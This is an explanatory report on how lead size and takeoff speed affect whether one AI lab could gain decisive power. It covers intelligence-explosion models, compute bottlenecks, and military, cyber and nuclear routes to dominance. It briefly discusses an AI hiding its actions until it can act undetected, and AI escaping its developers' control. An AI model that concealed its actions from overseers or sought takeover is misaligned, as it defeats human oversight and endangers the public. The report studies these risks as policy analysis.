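# How lead size and takeoff speed determine whether one AI lab's culture is decisive

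## What do lead, takeoff and decisive strategic advantage mean?

Frontier AI labs train some of the most capable AI systems of their day; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who study AI policy disagree about how much any single lab's character matters. Some expect that a safety-minded lab in the lead could steer the arrival of very capable AI, while others expect its rivals to bring about much the same result with or without it. Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead the lab is and how fast AI improves once AI systems help build their successors.

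Suppose a careful AI lab finds that its newest system can do something dangerous and holds it back for two months to fix the fault. If the lab is three weeks ahead of a careless competitor, the competitor will build and release a system with the same ability before the repair is done. The careful lab will have protected its own customers and delayed the danger by three weeks. If it is three years ahead, it can finish the repair and publish the method long before anyone else needs it. If the careless lab is ahead instead, a three-week lead gives it little that the careful lab won't soon have too, but a three-year lead leaves the world's most capable systems in careless hands for three years. How much can happen during a lead depends on how fast the technology is advancing, since three weeks of fast progress can equal three years of slow progress.

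Lab culture means the shared values and habits that determine what an AI developer does where no outside rule compels it. Running a safety test that nobody requires, even as a launch date approaches, is much better evidence of a lab's culture than running one the law requires. One lab's culture is decisive if changing it, while every other lab keeps its own culture, staff, money and chips, would change the overall outcome and not only that lab's products. The overall outcome includes whether people keep control of very capable AI and who ends up with power over whom. The other labs may still react to what the changed lab does, so a culture could be decisive because of how it alters rivals' behavior.

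### Lead and capability gap

A lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A capability gap is how much more capable the leader's systems are than the follower's at one moment. The same lead means a larger gap when progress is faster, just as two trains running an hour apart are farther apart when they travel faster. Test scores from a single date measure the gap, but calculating the lead also requires knowing how fast the follower is improving.

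A follower often advances faster than the leader did at the same stage, because it can learn from the leader's work. The passing of advances to followers is called spillover, and it happens through publication, staff moves, imitation, theft and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A leader that does safety work or delays, instead of advancing capability further, is using up its lead.

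### Takeoff, and how fast it might go

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom cared about speed because people can adapt during a takeoff that lasts decades, but in one that lasts hours they have to rely on preparations they have already made.

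Later writers have applied these labels to different timescales. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses "slow" for progress over months or years, most of which Bostrom would have called moderate. Two people can therefore agree that a takeoff would last eighteen months but disagree about whether that is slow. In this report, "fast" means days to months and "slow" means years or decades.

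Bostrom modelled the speed with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of turning that effort into greater ability. At first people supply most of the effort. If they supply it at a constant rate and the difficulty stays constant, ability rises in a straight line. At the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main driver of its further improvement, and effort then grows with ability. If effort is proportional to ability, *I*, and difficulty is constant, *I* grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If each gain also makes the next one easier, so that difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*² and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. CeSIA associates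 fast takeoff with this kind of accelerating growth. If difficulty instead rises in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel and ability rises in a straight line again. Whether the crossover leads to an explosion therefore also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

After the crossover, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement. If it accelerates through better algorithms, without needing more chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

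Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall around human level, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on his book, laid out his argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* and did not think it held. She found the step from a project's rapid progress to the crossover the most controversial. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvements only 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback has little effect until a product does a large share of its maker's work.

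One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance now looks weak. He suggested that a machine of human-level intelligence might leap ahead by quickly reading the whole internet. A commenter in Grace's group asked why such a machine would not already have read most of it on the way to human level. Developers have since built language models that way, so this source of easy gains is largely used up before takeoff begins. The objection does not apply to the feedback loop, which is the stronger part of Bostrom's case.

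### Why "soon" and "fast" are different claims

Timelines are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, and they leave open how long takeoff will last afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats the speed of capability gain as a separate point of dispute. It reports that some leaders of frontier labs expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, within one to four years. A large survey of AI researchers put the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task at 2047. Someone who accepts either date could expect a takeoff of three weeks or of twenty years.

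Beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be can still affect each other. Apart from *Takeoff*, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* states a link most directly. It argues that an early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely, and that the combination may be the safest one available. An early arrival also makes it more likely that today's leading labs are still ahead when takeoff starts, and the speed of takeoff determines how much a lead of a given number of weeks is worth.

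Speed also differs from continuity, which CeSIA describes as a measure of surprise. Progress can be very fast and still follow a trend that people could have predicted, or be slow on average but arrive in jumps. If progress were smooth but took only a few months, outsiders could follow the trend but would have hardly any time to act on it.

### Decisive strategic advantage, singleton, multipolar race

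Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The holder may choose not to use it. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is the United States at the end of the Second World War, when it alone had nuclear weapons. On his account, it could have imposed a single world order, but the moral, economic, political and human costs of a nuclear war of conquest were too high.

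Readers have doubted this example. One pointed out, in the discussion of this chapter that Grace (2014) opened in *Superintelligence 7*, that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group involved would have found it hard to do so for itself. This point matters more for AI companies, because a lab is a small group inside a state, and an advantage that would be decisive for the state need not be decisive for the lab.

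Much of the current talk about AI dominance concerns states. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", a phrase that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* places in his account of the leverage the United States might have. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the wider view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Its proponents reason that once AI does most AI research, the gap between leader and follower can only grow, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. They argue that the leader can then turn its AI into weapons and defences its opponents cannot match, and use these to stop all other AI programmes. The doctrine also assumes that the operators keep control of what they have built. If they lose control,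 the advantage belongs to the AI system, and the lab's intentions for the world matter much less than what its engineers managed to build into it.

Successful use of such an advantage could produce a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. A singleton could also form without conquest, if all advanced societies came to accept the same values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually arise, and saw the main danger as a whole civilisation going bad if its singleton did.

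The opposite case is a multipolar race, in which several developers stay close together and none can dictate terms to the others. Bostrom argued that the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff was not fast, because he expected growth to accelerate after the crossover.

The word "decisive" therefore has two uses that are easy to confuse. A lab might have a decisive strategic advantage while its culture made no difference, because any other lab in the same position would have used the advantage the same way. A lab that could never dominate its rivals might still have a decisive culture if its example changed how they all trained and released their systems.

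### The older dispute: one project or many

The idea of a single project racing ahead comes mainly from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk theorist who defended it in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson around 2008. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) repeated a summary he had often heard, in which one project builds one AI that goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage. People who gave him this summary usually went on to reject it. They expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many projects through trade and theft, and coalitions forming to counter any front-runner.

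They tended to cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for support. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread far more widely, and defended the second picture. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The weaker AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger one would. The strongest system would then arrive among near equals, and its maker could not take everyone by surprise. Christiano also proposed a way to measure this, predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At growth of 3% a year,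 output doubles in about 23 years; to double in four, it must grow by about 19% a year.

In the transcript published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that precursors always exist but their effects need not be proportionate. Chimpanzees, for example, have perhaps 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of the human impact on the planet. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so a small gain in skill can abruptly change its behaviour. He also thought the economy was a poor place to look for early signs, because regulators and bureaucracy would hold back weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for instance, would not get it to patients any sooner. He expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended.

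Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, while engineers will select AI for it, so AI's usefulness should increase more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Yudkowsky's counterexamples do show that similar technologies need not have similar impacts. But he describes them as scenarios that nobody has ruled out, which is not evidence that AI will follow one of them.

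Christiano's measure of takeoff doesn't capture how widely AI progress is shared, which matters for the careful and the careless lab. World output could double over four years while a single company supplied all the AI behind the growth. Kokotajlo wrote his post to argue that one project could dominate even in a gradual takeoff. Output may also be a bad proxy for takeoff, an objection that *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* raises against Christiano by name.

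In Grace's 2014 discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. For example, if AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. Christiano thought such a sudden shift in value unlikely, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. However, he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

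### Four combinations

Lead and takeoff speed can vary separately, so the two labs can be in any of four situations. In the grid, a small lead means weeks or a few months, and a large one means a year or more.

| | Slow takeoff (years or decades) | Fast takeoff (days to months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Small lead** | If rivals can soon offer whatever the careful lab holds back, can its culture change anything beyond its own products? | Does a head start of a few weeks grow into one that nobody can close, or does it run out before the lab can use it? |
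| **Large lead** | Does the lead survive years of spillover and government attention, and what could a careful lab do with it in the meantime? | If one lab goes through takeoff alone, does its culture settle the outcome, or does a government or an AI beyond the lab's control settle it? |

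## How does takeoff speed change what a lead is worth?

The worth of a lead depends on how much progress the leader makes during it. Suppose a follower stands today where the leader stood *L* months ago, and AI has since improved at *g* times its late-2026 speed. The capability gap, in months of progress at the late-2026 speed, is then

gap ≈ *L* × *g*

If the speed changed along the way, the gap is the area under the speed curve over the last *L* months:

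gap(*t*) = ∫ *g*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *t* − *L* to *s* = *t*

For example, if progress speeds up steadily from 1 to 10 times over four months, its average speed is 5.5 times and the gap is 22 months. The table gives the gap for a four-month lead at three constant speeds.

| Speed of progress (*g*) | Gap in months of late-2026 progress | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |
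| 10 | 40 | 50 |

The last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Epoch scores GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 125.8, and in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) it scores OpenAI's current flagship at 167. That 41-point rise took three and a half years. At ten times today's speed, two labs four months apart would differ by more than 41 points.

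Index points do not measure power, though. Nobody knows whether a point means the same at 220 as it did at 130, and a lab's power depends on which abilities have improved. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate narrow abilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the broad ones that raise economic output. They think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. A lab could be 40 months ahead in programming but only a few months ahead in running a factory. But they also see a risk that a small gap in technical skill could lead to a large gap in power.

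Dividing the gap in progress by the follower's speed gives the lead in time. A follower that is 40 months of progress behind, measured at today's speed, needs four months to reach the leader's present level if it too advances at ten times today's speed. If it still advances at today's speed, it needs more than three years.

### How the gap changes as AI speeds up

If two labs are four months apart and both speed up by the same amount at the same levels of capability, the follower repeats the leader's path four months later. Once both labs are progressing at ten times today's speed, the lead is still four months, but the gap in capability has grown from 4 months of today's progress to 40. If the leader holds back for a month at that speed, it gives up ten months of today's progress, compared with one month if it holds back now.

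The leader might instead cross a threshold, such as AI that can do all of its research, and speed up alone. If it then works at ten times today's speed, a four-month lead gives it 40 months of progress before the follower crosses the same threshold and speeds up too. After that, the follower is on the same path, four months behind. The leader pulls away only if something keeps the follower slow, whether too few chips, a method it cannot discover, or interference from the leader or a government. If the follower stayed at today's speed for a year, the gap would reach 112 months of progress, and at that speed the follower would need more than nine years to reach where the leader then stood. So anyone who expects a small lead to become permanent has to explain why the rival stays slow, or why the contest would be over within the four months.

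The lead disappears if progress runs into a ceiling. Once the leader stops advancing, the follower catches up within four months, however wide the gap was at its peak. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a literature survey, distinguishes systems that improve themselves from systems that can do so without limit. It covers a result by Zenil, who argues that language models cannot improve without bound by training on their own output, and would need a continuing supply of outside information or a kind of symbolic modelling. But arguments like this don't establish where the ceiling is, and one that lay ten years of progress away would hardly matter in a race that lasted one year.

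Progress can also stall well below any ultimate ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose that training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45%, and even eliminating the step's computing needs would reduce the total by only 50%. The leader can therefore at most double its training efficiency, and the follower can later do the same.

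Spillovers shrink *L*. If rivals learn from the leader fast enough to cut its lead from four months to one, the gap at ten times today's speed is 10 months instead of 40, still wider than today's 4. At three times today's speed, the gap is only 3 months, less than today's. The gap grows only if speed rises by a larger factor than the lead shrinks. At ten times today's speed, a lead of about 12 days would keep the gap where it is now.

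### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found in it

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff could produce a decisive lead. He accepted the forecast he attributed to Christiano, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and still put at least a 30% chance on a single project or AI gaining the ability to take over the world.

In chess, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and Kokotajlo applied the same scale to states' ability to wage war. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had such an advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, new kinds of warship made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He added that he was no historian. His claim that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910 is doubtful, because its army would have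 needed fuel and steel that the economy of 1910 could hardly have supplied.

If a 30-year lead was once decisive, and technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast in a soft takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Kokotajlo thought one AI project could get that far ahead even if the rest of the world together discovered far more. In his model, every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas is ahead. Leaks would reduce its lead, but he did not expect them to speed up as much as research would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

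In his scenario, the leading project starts one year ahead, and leaks cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which implies a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, more than he had assumed at the start. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range exceeds his 30-year mark.

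Readers of the post, including Christiano, replied that a secretive project would fall behind for lack of money. It would depend on its backers, while a company that sold its technology could spend the proceeds on more research. If the economy is growing very fast, backers rich enough to fund the leader one year may not be rich enough a few years later. Kokotajlo answered that investors already funded AI companies through years of losses, and that a project might need only about five such years. A lab can also avoid much of the dilemma by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, though customers can then try to distil the model.

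The other reply was that if progress depends mainly on chips rather than on the insights of a few people, a project can't stay ahead of everyone else combined without buying a large share of the world's chips. An organisation that could afford this would resemble a coalition of states more than a company. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo also considered whether rivals might form a coalition against the leader, but he thought they would find AI research harder to pool than trade, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

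Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because of a mistake that none of these critics found. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If all projects keep all their ideas secret, they are like identical cars accelerating one after another onto a motorway. The distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from published work, most of its acceleration comes from something like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, so the second car needs less time to cover it as both speed up.

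Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The lead is three years. If the rival's pace rises to 300 ideas a year, mostly through published work, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. In the formula, *L* has fallen tenfold while *g* has risen tenfold, so the gap is still worth three years of progress at the old speed. To keep a three-year lead at the new speed, the leader would need a gap worth thirty years of progress at the old speed. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

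He still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that a single company might do enough of the research itself to escape the problem. He judged, without a calculation, that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. In his revised model, how much acceleration adds to a lead's value depends on the share of the leader's progress that rivals cannot use. A lead keeps its length and gains value as progress accelerates if that share is close to 100%, but acceleration adds little if it is close to 10%.

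### When does software progress speed itself up?

How high *g* could go depends largely on whether AI systems that do AI research can keep making that research faster. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. Davidson and Houlden estimated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). By software they mean everything other than extra chips that improves AI, including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning.

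Davidson and Houlden's model, like Bostrom's equation, sets research effort against difficulty. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but it also uses up the easier ideas. With *S* for the level of software, the model is

growth rate of *S* ∝ (labour^*α* × chips^(1−*α*))^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *α* is the weight of labour relative to chips for experiments, *λ* is less than 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and *β* is the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour rises in proportion to *S*. If the number of chips stays the same, the equation becomes

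growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*λα* − *β*)

Growth therefore accelerates if *λα* is greater than *β*. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio *λα*/*β* the returns to software research, or *r*, so the condition for an explosion is *r* > 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Their estimate of *r* starts from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raised the figure to 4, because more efficient training also yields more capable models and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because the number of chips would not grow and because returns tend to worsen as a technology matures. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first,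 at about 60%. This probability depends heavily on the adjustments, and the same method would have given 50% if they had ended at 1.0 instead of 1.2.

An *r* of 1.2 also speeds up progress only gradually. With the model's median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. Returns then worsen as software nears its limits, and *r* falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits. Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that the AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. Based partly on interviews in which researchers guessed the effect, they estimate that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.

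These figures give a rough value for *g*. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional chips, so with a constant number of chips, an eightfold speed-up in software makes AI as a whole improve four times as fast. A four-month lead would then be worth 16 months of progress at today's pace. At the low and high ends of their range, it would be worth 4 months and 64 months.

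Their simulations also cover what happens after the initial jump:

| Progress at recent speed | Chance that it takes one year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

If a lab's four-month lead coincided with the fastest part of the explosion, the last column would give the chances of a gap of three or ten years. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the exact numbers. They are least sure how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated research. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems or make sure they are safe. A lab whose culture made it pause for these checks would advance more slowly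 than the estimates imply.

Cunningham and colleagues applied a similar condition to the present, when AI assists people but has not replaced them. They multiplied the returns to research, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power. They took the returns to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They used 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability, in units based on the Epoch index. Progress then keeps accelerating on its own if each additional index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimated the actual figure at 9%, using Anthropic engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which they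 consider exaggerated.

By this measure, a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. This is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which describes what would happen after AI had fully taken over the research. Both calculations assume that extra research labour can still achieve a lot when the number of chips doesn't grow.

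### Chips and experiments as a limit

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If new algorithms require large experiments, a lab with 900 times as much research labour might soon have more ideas than it has the chips to test. This is one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

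The disagreement is about how well labour can substitute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's formula allows a fair amount of substitution. With *α* at 0.5, 900 times the labour raises research input 30-fold, and after a deduction for duplicated work, research goes about 15 times as fast. Now suppose that labour and chips depend on each other more closely, as in the formula

research input = 2 / (1/labour + 1/chips)

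If both start at 1, research input also starts at 1. It rises to 1.998 with 900 times the labour, and would reach only 2 with infinite labour. This formula fits today's starting point as well as the other one does, but under it full automation would at most double research input.

Davidson and Houlden support their view with interviews conducted for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of a fast takeoff. Researchers thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress 40% more slowly, which suggests that they could make good use of labour when chips are scarce. Davidson and Houlden also cite a thought experiment about a lab with a thirtieth of the researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of the speed. If that lab would progress far more slowly than today's labs, labour must matter a great deal, and adding more should help. But labour could be scarce in that lab and plentiful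 in today's labs, which have 900 times as much, so the thought experiment does not show that adding more would help.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace experiments and got inconclusive results. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That shows how much labs value experiments, but not how much computing power smarter researchers could save by choosing better ones. Davidson and Houlden add that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Because those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, the number of these experiments that labs can run has never increased much. Davidson and Houlden therefore suspect that constant computing power would hurt progress less than it first appears.

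Chips may also limit progress after the experiments have succeeded. Some algorithms are useful only at a large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving the algorithms further adds nothing until the lab has more chips. Labs with equal numbers of chips would reach the same ceiling, the leader some months earlier. A rival with 20 units of computing power and slightly worse algorithms, say *A* = 9, would reach a capability of 180 and overtake the leader. If chips are the bottleneck, a four-month lead may stay worth not much more than it is now, and the careful lab's position depends more on how many chips it can buy than on when its AI took over the research.

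### Progress that has to wait for tests

Experiments outside the computer take time as well. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence alone can't make progress arbitrarily fast, because even a perfect researcher has to wait for the result of each test. In his model an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test. With probability *β* (unrelated to the *β* above), which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If *q* is the share of hypotheses that are productive, an agent with intelligence *β*₁ makes progress faster than one with *β*₂ by the factor

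speed-up = (*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*q*) / (*β*₂ + (1 − *β*₂)*q*)

For agents with intelligence 0.9 and 0.1, the speed-up is 1.7 if half of the hypotheses are productive and 4.8 if a tenth are. It rises toward a limit of 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels, as productive hypotheses become rarer. The smarter agent therefore has a large advantage only when good ideas are rare, and even then each test takes as long as before.

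In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting with fast tests, and 902 in a physical setting where each test took 100 times as long. Adding steps that required someone's authorisation also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital setting, the speed-up of the 0.9 agent over the 0.1 agent fell from 8.6 to 2.8.

The speed-up has a ceiling because Luuk defines intelligence as skill in choosing among given hypotheses. A cleverer researcher might also invent a quicker test, run many tests at once, or think of a new hypothesis. The figure of 9 depends on his rating the ordinary agent at 0.1, and when he used an almost random agent for comparison, the simulated speed-up reached 82. He says the model does not represent competitive races, so it does not directly apply to two labs. He also accepts that purely digital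 work can go very fast, and much of AI research is digital.

His point about waiting for results still affects what a lead is worth, because it implies that *g* differs between fields. Suppose two labs each use AI to design a new drug, the leader starts four months before the follower, and clinical trials take each lab two years. The leader's software may be 40 months of progress ahead, but its drug will reach patients only four months sooner.

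## When would being ahead give one developer decisive power?

A lab could have the most capable AI in the world and still have little power over anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from staying ahead and keeping control of the AI. The leader has to use its AI in a way that rivals can't resist, before they catch up or intervene. It could use force, attack computer networks, outgrow rival economies or change what people believe and want.

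### Why a small lead might be enough

The dominance doctrine holds that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead is enough to overpower everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected superintelligence (AI far beyond people at nearly all mental tasks) to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The leader would have to use this advantage before its rivals gained it too, so a lab four months ahead would have four months to act.

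Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. In their example, a decisive advantage might require AI at level 30 when competitors are at level 15. A rival at level 29 might still defend itself, or do enough damage in return to make an attack unattractive. This reply is strongest if progress is slow, because in a fast takeoff a few months might separate level 15 from level 30.

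They also consider the view, drawn from Ding and Dafoe's 2023 study of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced slowly, so AI may not speed up manufacturing much in the near term. A lab four months ahead might have much better weapon designs, but it has had only four extra months to build them. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Unless AI shortens construction as much as it shortens research, a lead of months will be over before the leader's new factories open, though better software for existing weapons would arrive sooner.

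Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in military capability has to be extremely fast or sudden, because other states could match gradual gains with projects of their own. It also has to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. They point out that such a leap would leave developers very little time to learn how to control the AI. The leader would therefore be most likely to lose control of its systems when they could make it dominant.

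### Nuclear retaliation

A state that can still launch nuclear weapons after being attacked is hard to dominate, whatever its rival's AI can do. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument to Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in November 2025. Winter-Levy gave the example of Russia. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States has limited leverage on issues Russia considers vital because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war.

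Lalwani named three ways to take away a state's ability to strike back. An attacker could destroy all of the state's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch decisions to its forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

To destroy every weapon, the attacker has to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same time. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could play recordings of submarines as decoys. One surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers are easier to find. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search, since machine learning is good at picking out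 vehicles in large numbers of satellite images. Defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster launchers.

Because the attacker needs complete success, even small error rates matter. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% for each launcher, the chance is about 90%, which leaves a one in ten risk of nuclear retaliation. Real errors would tend to cluster, because a dummy launcher that fools the AI once will probably fool it again. Clustering makes a perfect strike more likely, but it also leaves more launchers intact when the strike fails. The attacker can't rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to risk nuclear retaliation on the basis of an untested estimate.

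Winter-Levy accepted that AI could improve faster than other states adapt, leaving their weapons vulnerable for a time. Rivals might not notice if the leader's AI only made better use of intelligence that the leader already collected. If the leader had to fill the ocean with sensors or build a large missile shield, rivals would see the construction and have time to respond. Even in a fast takeoff, he expected armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt new technology than to acquire it. A lab also has no army, so it would need either a state's forces or AI that could replace them.

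### Cyberattack and persuasion

A company could attack computer networks without soldiers or new factories. Cyberattack may be the most plausible way to prevent nuclear retaliation, according to the summary accompanying the Rodriguez interview. A command bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but the leaders inside still need digital networks to reach their forces. An attacker with much better AI might find flaws in those networks that the defender does not know about. But the attacker could not test its malware on the real system, and if the attack partly failed, an alarmed nuclear power could still launch.

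Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. That record mostly reflects what human operators could do, so it is weak evidence about AI that finds and exploits flaws at scale. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair their own flaws, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more. Even a successful attack may not give lasting power, because defenders will repair their systems, unless the leader uses the interruption to gain something durable, such as a longer lead over a rival whose data centres are offline.

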